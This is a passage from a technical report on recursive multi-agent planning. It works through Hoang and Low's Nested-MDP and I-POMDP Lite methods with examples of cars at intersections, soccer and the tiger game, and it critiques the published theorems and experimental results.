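Storing the tables reduces the number of MDPs i must solve for level k from 2^k to 2k, because i no longer solves a lower level afresh each time a higher level refers to it. The 2k MDPs are j's at levels 0 to k − 1, i's at levels 0 to k − 2, and i's own at level k. No model of j refers to π_i^{k−1}, so i can skip its MDP at level k − 1. At level 10, i solves 20 MDPs instead of 1,024. Strict level-k needs only k + 1, because each level refers to just one other.

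This reuse is possible because each policy depends only on the state. The random player's policy has this property, and so does the best response to any policy that has it, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the property holds at every level. A level-3 Nested-MDP requires solving six MDPs, compared with 1,111 planning problems for a level-3 I-POMDP with ten models per level.

(The best action can also depend on how many steps are left. With discounting, though, the policy settles down as h grows, and Hoang and Low keep a single table per level.)

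With a fixed number of actions, one pass of value iteration takes on the order of |S|² operations, because it goes through every pair of current and next states. Solving about 2k MDPs with h passes each therefore takes O(k h |S|²) operations, which grows only linearly with the level k and with the horizon h.

The number of states is a more serious limit. Hoang and Low's intersection has more than 18,000 states for two cars, or roughly 134 combinations of position and speed per car. A third car would raise the total to about 2.4 million and multiply |S|² by 18,000.

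The tables also stay valid only while the weights stay the same. Zhu and colleagues re-estimate the weights from the other agent's play. In their strict version, the planner solves its MDPs once, but in the mixed version it has to solve them again after every update, because changing the weights changes the best responses at higher levels.

### A crossing worked by hand

Suppose two cars arrive at an intersection at right angles, and each chooses once whether to wait or go. A car that waits loses 1, and a car that goes while the other waits loses nothing. If both go, they crash and each loses 100. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, and *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a seminal model of intersections that uses it.

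Let q be i's predicted probability that j goes. The expected penalty for i is 100q if it goes and 1 if it waits, so i should go only if q is below 0.01. At level 0, q is 0.5, which makes the expected penalty for going 50, so the car waits. A level-1 car predicts that the other car will wait, so it goes.

| Level | Strict: predicted chance that j goes | Strict: choice | Uniform mix: predicted chance that j goes | Uniform mix: choice |
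|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | wait | 0.5 | wait |
| 1 | 0 | go | 0 | go |
| 2 | 1 | wait | 0.5 | wait |
| 3 | 0 | go | 0.33 | wait |
| 4 | 1 | wait | 0.25 | wait |
| 10 | 1 | wait | 0.1 | wait |
| 100 | 1 | wait | 0.01 | either |

The strict choices alternate forever, as they did for the robots in the passage. Under the uniform mix, level 2 averages a car that waits and a car that goes. Going would carry a 50 per cent risk of a crash, which is far too high, so level 2 waits. Level 3 averages two cars that wait and one that goes. Each further level adds another waiting car to the average, so level k predicts that j goes with probability 1/k, and every level from 2 to 99 waits.

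At level 100, going and waiting both cost 1, so the car picks one at random. This raises the average again, so levels 101 to 149 wait. The next tie comes at level 150, and ties then recur every 50 levels. The predicted chance of going approaches 0.01, the probability that each car goes in the game's symmetric equilibrium. The uniform mix works like fictitious play, with reasoning levels in place of past rounds.

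Designers are unlikely to compute a hundred levels, so in practice a car at level 2 or above that uses a uniform mix will wait. This is sensible because the penalty is only 1 if the other car also waits. A strict level-3 car goes because it is certain that the other car is at level 2, and the penalty is 100 if the other car is actually at level 1.

The insurance comes from the cost of a crash. If a crash cost only 5, a level-5 car would already be indifferent.

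The result also depends on leaving the random player out of the mix above level 0. In the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues, with its average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, the random player always has at least 22 per cent of the weight, so q never falls below 0.11. As a result, every car that plans will wait, whatever its level.

### Two cars with the same program

When two level-1 cars meet, they crash. Each has solved its MDP correctly and chosen the best response to a car that waits, but the other car also goes. Two level-0 cars both wait, and so do two level-2 cars under either version. If both cars wait forever at a penalty of 1 per step, the discounted total with γ = 0.99 is 100, the same as the penalty for a crash.

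To cross, the cars have to choose different actions, but two cars at the same level always choose the same one, like the robots in the passage. Raising both cars to a higher level does not help, and choosing randomly among optimal actions helps only when there is a tie. This matters for a manufacturer that installs the same planner in every car.

Economists have studied the same problem in market entry. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of level-k models, analyses a two-player game in which a player who enters alone earns *a* (*a* > 1) and the one who stays out earns 1. If both enter or both stay out, neither earns anything. With strict levels, counted from 0 as in this report, levels 0 and 2 enter while levels 1 and 3 stay out.

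If a share v of the population is at a level that enters, two random players coordinate with probability 2v(1 − v), which is at most one half. This can still be higher than in the symmetric equilibrium. With a = 3, players coordinate 37.5 per cent of the time in equilibrium, compared with 50 per cent when half the population is at a level that enters. The survey calls this coordination an accidental by-product of differences in how people think, and says it would fail if everyone thought alike.

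At the crossing, however, a mix of levels is much less attractive, because a clash costs far more than a missed opportunity. If a share v of cars goes, a car's average cost per encounter is 100v² + (1 − v). This is 25.5 with an even split and 1 in the symmetric equilibrium. The average cost is lowest when one car in 200 goes, but then both cars wait in nearly every encounter.

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports both kinds of failure in a more realistic simulation. The cars steer, brake and accelerate, planning one second ahead in quarter-second steps. The hierarchy is strict, but a level-0 car here treats all the others as stationary obstacles, so it drives as though they would give way. A level-1 car is therefore cautious and a level-2 car aggressive, the reverse of the order in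 the worked example.

When Tian and colleagues put three level-1 cars at a T-junction, each yielded to the others and none moved. Three level-2 cars collided at all three types of intersection the team modelled. When a level-2 car met two level-1 cars, the level-2 car went first and the others let it through. The team chose these starting positions to show the problem. In 2,000 episodes from random positions, deadlocks and collisions did not always occur, but a level-2 car among other level-2 cars still had the lowest success rate of any combination.

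They also tried a car that estimated the other cars' levels as it drove. It resolved the conflicts that fixed-level cars had not, though it sometimes took too long. At a roundabout, it and a level-1 car yielded to each other for so long that the run counted as a deadlock.

Human drivers have right-of-way rules for this purpose. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) build such rules into the model by naming a leader and a follower in each pair of cars. The car closer to entering the intersection leads. If the two are level, the car on the right leads, and if that does not settle it, a car going straight leads one turning. The follower takes the action with the best worst-case outcome, and the leader plans its own action knowing this.

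In the worked example, the follower's worst case is −100 if it goes and −1 if it waits, so it waits and the leader goes. A level-0 and a level-1 car would make the same choices, but here a rule both drivers know assigns the roles. The rule can fail when four cars arrive at once from four directions. Each car then has another on its right, so each leads one neighbour and follows the other, and Li and colleagues warn that all four may get stuck.

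### The simulated intersection

Hoang and Low's test used a 7 by 7 grid with some cells blocked. The autonomous car starts in the bottom row and heads north, while a car with a simulated human driver starts in the leftmost column and heads east. At each step, a car can slow down, move forward, move forward to the left or right, or move fast forward. These actions have speed levels of 0, 1 and 2, and a car can change its speed by only one level at a time. The penalty is 1 for each action and 100 for an accident, in which the cars enter the same cell or cross paths. The discount factor is 0.99.

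In the grid problem, the state includes both cars' current speeds, and a car that has slowed to speed 0 cannot go fast forward on its next move. This gives the planner some warning, so the autonomous car can adjust as the other approaches instead of relying on a single guess, as it must in the one-step crossing.

Hoang and Low ran the autonomous car through 800 episodes at each of levels 0, 1 and 2. Their score was 100 times the accident rate plus the average relative delay, which is the number of actions taken beyond the minimum of three, divided by three. One accident in every 300 crossings adds as much to the score as one extra action in every crossing. Lower scores are better, and levels 1 and 2 both scored lower than level 0.

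The weakness is that the driver was a script, not a person. The script estimated how likely each of its actions was to cause an accident on the next step, assuming the autonomous car chose its own action at random. It then picked mostly from the actions with the lowest risk.

An agent that assumes the other acts randomly is almost a level-0 agent, which is what a level-1 planner assumes its opponent to be. The scripted agent differs in that it looks only one step ahead, ignores delay, and sometimes takes a riskier action, but the test's design still favours the Nested-MDP. Hoang and Low conclude only that the method works when the other agent is rational as they define it.

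The experiment also provides little evidence about level 2. Half of a level-2 planner's prediction comes from a level-1 driver, who expects the autonomous car to plan for itself, and the test included no such driver. But real drivers watch an approaching car and judge whether it is about to stop. A driver who had learned that autonomous cars usually give way would go, which a level-1 car would not expect.

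Small departures from the model can also matter. In the one-step crossing, suppose the other driver waits 95 per cent of the time. The level-1 car's prediction is then off by only five percentage points, but going carries an average penalty of 5, five times the penalty for waiting. Hoang and Low prove that the loss from a wrong prediction is at most proportional to the size of the error, but the factor can be large when the penalty for an accident is large.

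### Soccer against four opponents

The soccer game is a harder test because the players' interests are directly opposed. Two players, one of whom has the ball, move on a 4 by 5 grid. At each step, both choose to move in one of four directions or stand still, and their moves are carried out in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. A player who carries the ball into the goal gains a point, and the opponent loses one. The discount factor is 0.9, so an early goal is worth more than a late one.

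Hoang and Low compared three planners: a level-1 Nested-MDP player, an MDP player and a Nash-Q player. The MDP player is at level 0 because it assumes that its opponent moves at random, and Nash-Q is an algorithm that finds an equilibrium strategy. Each planner played against four opponents, which used Nash-Q, an MDP, random moves, and hand-written rules for scoring and blocking. A game ended with the first goal, or in a draw with probability 0.1 at each step, and each competition lasted until 10,000 games had produced a goal. The table shows how many of those goals each planner scored.

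| Opponent | Nash-Q player | Nested-MDP player (level 1) | MDP player (level 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-Q | 4,970 | 4,955 | 2,393 |
| MDP | 7,602 | 7,558 | 4,983 |
| Random | 9,771 | 9,936 | 9,770 |
| Hand-built | 5,575 | 6,069 | 2,880 |

Modelling the opponent helps a lot. Against Nash-Q, the MDP player scores less than a quarter of the goals, and the Nested-MDP player scores about half. No player can do much better than half against Nash-Q, because the game is symmetric and an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. According to Hoang and Low, the MDP player attacks well but defends poorly because it does not predict that its opponent will head for the goal.

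The differences between the Nested-MDP and Nash-Q players are smaller. In 10,000 games between equal players, chance alone shifts the number of wins by about 50, so their results against the Nash-Q and MDP opponents are effectively tied. The Nested-MDP player wins more often against the random and hand-built opponents. Nash-Q's equilibrium strategy guards against the worst case, and Hoang and Low argue that it misses chances to score against opponents who never produce it.

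Against the random opponent, the MDP player's assumption is exactly right, so its policy should be the best available, yet the Nested-MDP player scored 166 more goals. This is probably because the table counts all goals equally, while the planners discount later ones. In the competition, the MDP player needed 7.8 moves per goal and the Nested-MDP player needed 9.7. The same effect appears against the MDP opponent, which the level-1 player models exactly. The level-1 player scores about as many goals as Nash-Q but needs only 5.4 moves per goal instead of 7.4.

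The hand-built opponent is the most informative of the four because none of the planners had the right model of it. The Nested-MDP player scored 494 more goals than Nash-Q, so treating the opponent as a self-interested level-0 planner apparently predicted its behavior well enough to be useful.

But all these matches were at level 1, where there is nothing to mix, so they do not test the weighted average. Hoang and Low also did not include an opponent that models the Nested-MDP player. A level-2 opponent could predict the level-1 player's moves and plan around them, as the deeper player does in matching pennies. The equilibrium player forgoes some goals against weak opponents in return for protection against such an opponent.

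### When the other agent's goals are unknown

The Nested-MDP planner needs j's rewards to compute j's policies, and at a real intersection i may not know those rewards. Suppose j is driving someone to hospital and loses 60 by waiting. As a level-0 agent, j expects to lose 50 by going, so it goes. If i is at level 1, it correctly models j as level 0, but if it assumes that j loses only 1 by waiting, it predicts that j will wait, so i goes too and they crash.

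Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, extend the recursion to this case. In their Social MDPs, every agent sees the state but has to infer what the others want. Each agent has a physical goal g_i, such as moving an object to a certain place, and a social goal χ_ij, which is a number that says how much it cares about j's reward. Its reward at level l is

$$R_i^l = r_i(s,a_i,g_i) + \chi_{ij}\, \tilde R_j^{\,l-1} - c(a_i)$$

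where r_i is the reward from the physical goal, R̃_j is i's estimate of j's reward, and c is the cost of the action. An agent with a positive χ_ij helps j, and one with a negative χ_ij hinders it. A level-0 agent solves a plain MDP for its physical goal. A level-1 agent also estimates the other's physical goal, and a level-2 agent estimates the other's social goal too.

The agent begins with equal probabilities for all the goals j might have. After each step, it raises the probability of the goals that would explain what j just did. Tejwani and colleagues use a softmax for the lower-level policies, which gives better actions a higher probability but never reduces the others to zero. With policies like Hoang and Low's, which put all their probability on optimal actions, a single slightly inferior move by j would rule out j's true goal for good.

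In one example from *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, a yellow robot wants to water a tree, and a red robot is trying to hinder it. The yellow robot can move the yellow watering can easily, but the red one only with difficulty. At level 1, it assumes that the red robot has only a physical goal, so it keeps trying and failing to move the yellow can. At level 2, it recognises that the red robot is hindering it and gives up on that can.

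The added inference requires more computation, because the planner must solve MDPs for each goal it considers possible. Tejwani and colleagues regard their method as complementary to I-POMDPs, since their agents reason about one another's rewards while I-POMDP agents reason about one another's beliefs. An agent could in principle do both, but they expect the combined problem to become intractable quickly.

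## A game with hidden state, solved with I-POMDP Lite

Both cars at the intersection could see the whole state. When agent i cannot, it has to plan using a belief over states, and in a full I-POMDP that belief also covers what j believes. In Hoang and Low's I-POMDP Lite, i keeps a belief over states only and predicts j's actions with a Nested-MDP, as though j saw the state and assumed that i saw it too.

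The argument for I-POMDP Lite is that a planner must approximate larger I-POMDPs so crudely that its policy may be poor. Solving a simpler problem almost exactly could do better if the prediction of j is good enough.

### From a prediction to a plan

Agent i solves the Nested-MDPs before play starts, which gives it the predicted strategy π̂_j(s, a_j). To plan, i needs joint probabilities for the state and j's next action. Since π̂_j already gives the action probabilities for every state, the joint belief splits into two factors:

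$$b(s,a_j) = b(s)\,\hat\pi_j(s,a_j)$$

Only b(s) changes during play. With ten states, three actions and 1,000 stored beliefs, agent i keeps 10,030 numbers instead of 30,000. The saving over a full I-POMDP is far larger.

The expected reward of an action averages over both factors:

$$R(b,a_i) = \sum_{s,a_j} R_i(s,a_i,a_j)\,\hat\pi_j(s,a_j)\,b(s)$$

After acting and observing o, i updates its belief:

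$$b'(s') = \beta\,O_i(s',a_i,o)\sum_s T(s,a_i,a_j,s')\,\hat\pi_j(s,a_j)\,b(s)$$

The value of a belief with n + 1 steps left is then

$$V_{n+1}(b) = \max_{a_i}\Big[R(b,a_i) + \gamma\sum_{a_j,o}\Pr(a_j,o\mid b,a_i)\,V_n(b')\Big]$$

These are the equations of an ordinary POMDP with π̂_j inserted, and value iteration converges for them at the same rate.

### Does i see what j does?

The last two equations are correct only if i sees j's action, an unstated assumption. The belief update sums over states but not over j's actions, so i must know which action j took to compute it. The Bellman equation likewise gives i a separate next belief for each pair of a_j and o.

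That assumption is reasonable at an open intersection, but the original I-POMDP does not make it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi state that agents may have to infer what others did from the effects on the environment, and their update sums over a_j. In *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, Sonu and Doshi study I-POMDPs of this kind and note that observations reveal more about the other agent once i is less uncertain about the state.

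Zhang and Doshi (2022), in *sIPOMDPLite-Net*, restate I-POMDP Lite with the sum put back:

$$b'(s') = \beta\,O_i(s',a_i,o)\sum_{s,a_j} T(s,a_i,a_j,s')\,\hat\pi_j(s,a_j)\,b(s)$$

A Bellman equation that matches this update would branch only on o. However, the neural network they built on the framework still takes j's actual action as an input to its belief update, so the program relies on the 2013 assumption even though the equation does not.

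The difference can be large, because a j that sees the state reveals it through its actions. Suppose two salvage crews, i and j, are looking for a wreck that lies in either the east bay or the west bay, and i thinks the two equally likely. Crew i can scan once with a sonar that is right 70 per cent of the time. It must then choose a bay, earning 10 if it is right and losing 10 if it is wrong. The Nested-MDP predicts that j heads straight for the wreck.

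If i uses the 2013 equations, it expects to watch j set off, learn where the wreck is, and earn 10. If i cannot see j, i has only the sonar, and its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Extra information never lowers the value of an optimal plan, so when j's actions are hidden, the 2013 equations may overestimate the value but never underestimate it.

Seeing j's action can also mislead i. Suppose i sees j head east, but j is relying on a sonar no better than i's. If i's own sonar points west, the two readings cancel, and the correct probability for east is 0.5. The 2013 update gives 1, because in its model j would never head east if the wreck were in the west. No later reading can change that belief. The summed update avoids this error, but only by ignoring j's movements.

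### Planning from a sample of beliefs

A plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation has a value in every state. The list of those values is called an α-vector, and the plan's value at belief b is their average weighted by b. V_n is the maximum over a finite set of α-vectors, but the set grows very quickly. If there are N vectors for n steps, there can be

$$|A_i|\,N^{|A_j||\Omega_i|}$$

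for n + 1 steps. With three actions for each agent and eight observations, 3 vectors for one step become 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, for two. Without the branching on j's action, the exponent would be 8 instead of 24, and there would be 19,683.

Hoang and Low therefore use point-based value iteration, a standard POMDP method that samples a finite set B of beliefs reachable from the starting belief and keeps only the best vector for each. One backup, which extends the plan by a step, works as follows:

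1. For each action a_i, compute the immediate reward in every state, averaged over j's predicted actions.
2. For each combination of a_i, a_j and o, work out what each stored vector α′ is worth one step earlier:

$$\alpha(s) = \gamma\,\hat\pi_j(s,a_j)\sum_{s'} O_i(s',a_i,o)\,T(s,a_i,a_j,s')\,\alpha'(s')$$

3. For each belief in B and each a_i, choose the new vector with the highest value at that belief for every pair (a_j, o), and add the chosen vectors to the immediate rewards.
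4. For each belief, keep the result for the best a_i.

The assumption that i sees j's action is used in step 3, where i may continue differently after each a_j. If j's actions were hidden, the planner would first sum each vector's results over a_j and then choose one vector per observation.

Hoang and Low give the running time of a backup as O(|A_i||A_j||Ω_i||B|²|S|), which is the time taken by the comparisons in step 3. Step 2 adds a term proportional to |B||S|², which is smaller only if there are more sampled beliefs than states. They give the running time of the whole computation for h steps, including the Nested-MDPs up to level k, as O(h|S|(k|S| + |B|²)) when the numbers of actions and observations are fixed, so it grows only linearly with the reasoning level.

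### When an MDP can stand in for j

This solution depends on predicting j, whose sensors are noisy, with a model of j that sees everything. Hoang and Low support the substitution with a theorem about level 0. The theorem compares two versions of j that both assume i acts uniformly at random. One sees the state s and solves an MDP, while the other has a belief b and solves a POMDP. Let Q_n(s, a_j) and Q_n(b, a_j) be the values they assign to action a_j with n steps left.

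Suppose that b gives state s a probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose also that, whatever the state and the actions, one next state and one observation each have a probability of at least 1 − ε/2. Theorem 1 then says that

$$\big|Q_n(s,a_j) - Q_n(b,a_j)\big| \le \varepsilon\; O\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where R_max and R_min are j's highest and lowest rewards for a single step, and the O on the right hides a constant factor.

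The theorem mostly requires that j starts out nearly certain of the state and that almost nothing happens by chance afterwards. Hoang and Low read it as a result about agents with fine sensing and actuation, but the condition on observations only requires them to be predictable, and a broken sensor that always gives the same reading satisfies it. A game in which j rolls a die at every step and sees the result clearly fails this condition, though an MDP would describe that j well.

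The proof also gives j a separate belief for each action that i might have taken, as though j saw i's actions. Without this assumption, the theorem is false even at ε = 0. Suppose i can move a prize between two boxes, and j must guess which box holds it but sees nothing. The condition holds because every pair of actions leads to one certain next state and j's observation is always the same. But if j treats i as noise, it loses track of the prize after one step, which would never happen if j saw the state.

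### A missing factor

Even when j does see i's actions, the bound is too small. Write D for (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), the largest possible difference between two total rewards, and e_n for the largest gap between the two values with n steps left. Hoang and Low prove the theorem by induction on n. Agent j's doubt about the current state costs it at most εD. An unlikely transition or observation on the next step costs at most another εD, discounted by γ. If neither occurs, j is again nearly certain of the state, and the gap is at most e_n. Together,

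$$e_{n+1} \le (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon D + \gamma\, e_n$$

The proof treats the right-hand side as ε times O(D) once more and stops there. But the hidden constant has grown, and it grows again at every step. Unrolling the recurrence gives

$$e_n \le \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon D$$

so the bound needs an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the multiplier in front of εD is 39, and with γ = 0.99 it is 199.

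A simple case shows that a more careful proof could not remove the factor. Agent j earns 1 per step on a path, but at each step it falls with probability ε/2 into one of two pits that look the same, and it stays there permanently. In each pit, one of two levers earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing, and which one earns depends on the pit. If j sees the state, it always pulls the right lever. If it cannot tell the pits apart or observe what it earns, it averages half as much. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the two versions of j differ in value by about 0.25 on the path, or 25 times εD. The ratio keeps rising as γ approaches 1, so multiplying the original bound by a fixed constant would not make it hold.

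### From values to actions

Agent i needs to predict j's action, and two agents can choose differently even when they value their options almost identically. Hoang and Low only conjecture that the policies are more likely to agree as ε falls.

A sufficient condition is easy to derive. Let Δ be the bound on the difference in values, and let a* be the best action for the j that sees state s. For the j with belief b, a* is worth at least Q_n(s, a*) − Δ, and any other action a is worth at most Q_n(s, a) + Δ. Both therefore choose a* whenever

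$$Q_n(s,a^*) - \max_{a\neq a^*} Q_n(s,a) > 2\Delta$$

The best action has to lead the second best by more than twice the bound. An exact tie never satisfies this.

The condition is hard to meet. For a level-0 car at the crossing, waiting was worth 49 more than going, and rewards spanned a range of 100. In a longer game with the same difference and range, and γ = 0.99, the corrected bound would guarantee agreement between the policies only for ε below about 0.000012. The policies may well agree at much larger values of ε, but the theorem does not prove it.

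The argument also does not cover higher levels. A level-1 j responds to a prediction of i's actions. Even a very small difference in value can change one of those predicted actions, and that single change can completely change j's best response. The argument would extend to a higher level only if the best action at every level below were better than the alternatives by a large enough margin.

### Ten states and two opponents

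Hoang and Low tested I-POMDP Lite in a zero-sum game where each player has three actions. The game has ten states and eight observations. Six states usually produce an observation of their own, and the other four form two pairs, with each pair sharing one observation. Each competition lasts 40 stages, with γ = 0.95, and the scores are averages over 1,000 competitions.

Hoang and Low compared the I-POMDP Lite player with one that solves a level-1 I-POMDP approximately, using a sample of j's possible beliefs. Each played separately against a POMDP opponent, which is the kind the I-POMDP player models, and an MDP opponent that sees the state, which is the kind the Lite player models. Hoang and Low then repeated the test with ten observations, one for each state, that were correct at least 80 per cent of the time.

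| Player and planning horizon | 8 obs.: vs POMDP | 8 obs.: vs MDP | 8 obs.: planning time (s) | 10 obs.: vs POMDP | 10 obs.: vs MDP | 10 obs.: planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, 2 steps | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177.35 | 5.70 | −9.62 | 815.28 |
| I-POMDP, 3 steps | out of memory | out of memory | – | out of memory | out of memory | – |
| Lite, 1 step | 15.22 | 15.18 | 0.02 | 11.18 | 20.25 | 0.03 |
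| Lite, 3 steps | 17.40 | 24.23 | 0.45 | 14.89 | 27.49 | 0.95 |
| Lite, 8 steps | 17.42 | 24.66 | 17.11 | 14.99 | 26.91 | 24.10 |
| Lite, 10 steps | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24.38 | 15.01 | 26.91 | 33.74 |

The scores have margins of ±1.4 to ±1.8. Against the MDP opponent, the Lite player wins easily and the I-POMDP player loses, heavily in the first game. Each result fits the player's assumption about what its opponent can see.

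The scores against the POMDP opponent are more surprising, because the I-POMDP player does worse even though it has the right model. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to its short horizon. The player could plan only two steps ahead, since a third used up a server's 24 gigabytes of memory after ten hours. In the first game, the third step raised the number of interactive states from 66,110 to 1,587,010, a factor of 24, because j's three actions and eight observations can combine in 24 ways.

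But the horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because the Lite player scores higher than its two-step rival even when it looks only one step ahead. The difference is within the margins of error in the first game but not in the second, where the Lite player scores 11.18 and its rival 5.70. Looking more than three steps ahead also adds very little to the Lite player's score.

Hoang and Low also suggest that a POMDP opponent with reasonably good sensors behaves much like an MDP opponent, citing the growth in the Lite player's lead over its rival from about 4 to about 9 when the sensors improved. This may be right, but it would only explain why the wrong model does little harm, not why it beats the right one. The rival's sampling may have made it less accurate. If the experiments followed the published equations, the Lite player also saw its opponent's actions, which an I-POMDP player as originally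 defined does not. The results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Theorem 1 does not settle the matter either. If an observation is correct exactly 80 per cent of the time, ε is at least 0.4. With γ = 0.95, the corrected bound is then about 16 times the largest possible difference in value.

Another test in the first game used a hybrid opponent. At each stage, it learned the exact state with probability p and followed the MDP policy; otherwise it followed the POMDP policy. As p rose, the I-POMDP player's score fell rapidly and the I-POMDP Lite player's advantage grew. Hoang and Low conclude that overestimating what an opponent can observe is safer than underestimating it.

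That is plausible for a zero-sum game, since an opponent that sees more can do more damage. But the I-POMDP player in the test lost because its designers had left an opponent that sees the state out of its models. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition, j's observation function is part of its type, so i could have given some probability to a j that sees the state and learned from play which kind it faced.

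I-POMDP Lite is much faster than the I-POMDP planner. In a game with 100 states and 20 observations, it planned 100 steps ahead in about six and a half hours, while the I-POMDP planner failed to plan two steps ahead in twelve. In the ten-state games, the Lite planner's time rose more than 20-fold between horizons of one and three steps and grew roughly linearly only at longer horizons, although Hoang and Low describe it as growing linearly with the horizon. Raising the reasoning level hardly affected the total time at a horizon of ten, because planning over beliefs takes much longer than solving the Nested-MDPs.

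### The tiger game again

In the tiger game, the same assumption that j sees the state ruins the plan. If j could see the tiger, it would immediately open the other door and earn 10. It would never listen, because it would have nothing to find out. Every level of the Nested-MDP assumes that j sees the state, so all levels make the same prediction. The real j starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, so it listens. The predicted probability of listening is therefore 0 when the true probability is 1, the largest possible prediction error.

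Because opening a door sends the tiger to a random side, the error makes i believe that the tiger moves at every step and that each growl is out of date by the next step. After each growl, i's belief about the tiger's side goes to 0.85 or 0.15 and no further. It must be 0.9 certain of the tiger's side to open a door, so it listens forever, with a reward of −1 per step.

In fact, j listens for the first two steps and the tiger stays where it is. Agent i could listen twice, then open a door if the two growls agree or listen again if they don't. Over three steps that plan earns 2.7 on average, while I-POMDP Lite loses 3. Even a level-0 agent that treats j as noise does better than I-POMDP Lite, because after two matching growls the level-0 agent is sure enough to open a door on the last step.

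Nothing that happens during play corrects the prediction. Hoang and Low's observation function does not depend on j's action, so i hears no creak when j opens a door. Adding creaks would not help, because i usually hears silence when j listens, and the model treats that silence as a misheard creak because it assigns zero probability to j listening. If i could see j's actions directly, the 2013 update would fail at the first step, because it would multiply every state's probability by zero and the results could not be rescaled to add up to 1.

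Theorem 1 gives no useful guarantee here. After a door opens, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, so ε must be at least 1, and j's belief of 0.5 is far from certainty.

One could instead give j a belief but let it plan less carefully, using QMDP, a fast approximation for POMDPs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes QMDP as treating the environment as fully observable after the current step. A QMDP agent computes the MDP's action values and averages them over its belief. At a belief of 0.5, it would value opening a door at −45 plus the future value and listening at −1 plus the same future value, so it would listen, and i would predict its action correctly.

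It would do so only because listening is the cheapest safe action. If j could also wait at no cost, a QMDP agent would wait for ever, since it always expects to learn the state for free on the next step. The prediction would also require i to track what j has heard, which is the work that the Nested-MDP was designed to avoid. (Zhang and Doshi use a version of QMDP to compute i's own plan, which raises no such difficulty, because i knows its own belief.)

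### What a j that sees everything cannot do

Listening in the tiger game is an example of information gathering. A Nested-MDP assumes that j already sees the state, which would leave j no reason to listen, look round a corner or run a test. It therefore will not predict that j gives up reward to gain information. It also cannot predict how j's behaviour changes with what j has found out, because its policy is a table with one entry per state. *NestRL* describes the same problem for agents that adapt to each other, where the best action depends on the history of the interaction and not just on the current situation.

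The model also leaves out deception. A bluff in poker works because the opponent cannot see the cards. If i models j as seeing them, it expects j to call every bluff, so it never bluffs. It also doesn't expect j to bluff, because the modelled j assumes that i sees the cards. The model leaves out teaching for the same reason. If i knows that a bridge is out, it expects no benefit from warning a partner that it believes can see the bridge.

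Overestimating j's senses can lead i to take unsafe risks. Suppose a parked lorry hides i's car from j at the intersection. The Nested-MDP predicts that j will see the car and wait, so i goes. The real j thinks the road is empty and goes too. As in the one-step crossing, i should go only if the risk is below 1 per cent, but the model cannot represent the chance that j has missed the car.

Later planners have worked without the assumption. *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) presents a tree-search method that builds a separate tree of beliefs for each reasoning level and explores only the parts of j's model that matter for i's current belief. The method found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite, in some cases more than 50 times faster, and planned effectively in a problem with over 88,000 states.

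The method must still assume that j reasons at one specific level. According to *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023), researchers had demonstrated such tree-search planners only in settings where the planner knows the other agent's type.

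## How prediction errors turn into lost reward

In the tiger game, I-POMDP Lite got j's action wrong in every state, and agent i did worse than if it had treated j as noise. Most predictions are only partly wrong. The loss then depends on how much reward i loses for a given error in its prediction, and on whether small errors at lower levels of the hierarchy stay small by the time they affect i's plan.

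### The policy-loss theorem

Let π_j(s, a_j) be the probability that j really takes action a_j in state s. The prediction error is the largest gap between this true strategy and the predicted strategy π̂_j:

$$\varepsilon_p = \max_{s,a_j} \big|\pi_j(s,a_j) - \hat\pi_j(s,a_j)\big|$$

The policy loss δ_n is the most that i can forgo over n steps, from any starting belief, by planning against π̂_j instead of π_j. Hoang and Low prove that

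$$\delta_n \le 2\,\varepsilon_p\,|A_j|\,R_{\max}\left[\gamma^{n-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{3\gamma|\Omega_i|}{1-\gamma}\right)\right]$$

Here |A_j| is the number of actions j has and |Ω_i| is the number of observations i can receive. Hoang and Low define R_max as i's largest reward for a single step, but if rewards can be negative, the proof needs R_max to be the largest absolute value of that reward. The theorem also covers the Nested-MDP, because I-POMDP Lite reduces to it when i sees the state.

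The proof compares the true world, where j follows π_j, with the predicted world, where j follows π̂_j. It first bounds the error in the immediate reward for i's action, which i averages over j's possible actions. Each probability in that average is off by at most ε_p and multiplies a reward of at most R_max, so the average is off by at most ε_p|A_j|R_max.

After acting, i sees j's action and an observation, the pair (a_j, o), and updates its belief. The prediction error distorts both the probability of the pair and the updated belief. The error in the belief can be large. Suppose i thinks states A and B are equally likely, and predicts that j turns back with probability 0.01 in B and never in A, when j really turns back with probability 0.01 in both. If j turns back, i becomes certain of B when its belief should stay at 0.5. But j turns back only once in a hundred steps on average. Hoang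 and Low show that the error in the belief, multiplied by the true probability of the pair, never exceeds 2ε_p. The probability of the pair is off by at most ε_p. Since the value of a belief changes by at most R_max/(1 − γ) per unit of change in the belief, each of the |A_j||Ω_i| pairs contributes an error of at most 3ε_pR_max/(1 − γ) to the future value.

Let e_n be the largest gap between the best achievable values in the two worlds with n steps left. Putting the pieces together gives a recurrence over the horizon:

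$$e_n \le \gamma\, e_{n-1} + \varepsilon_p|A_j|R_{\max}\left(1 + \frac{3\gamma|\Omega_i|}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

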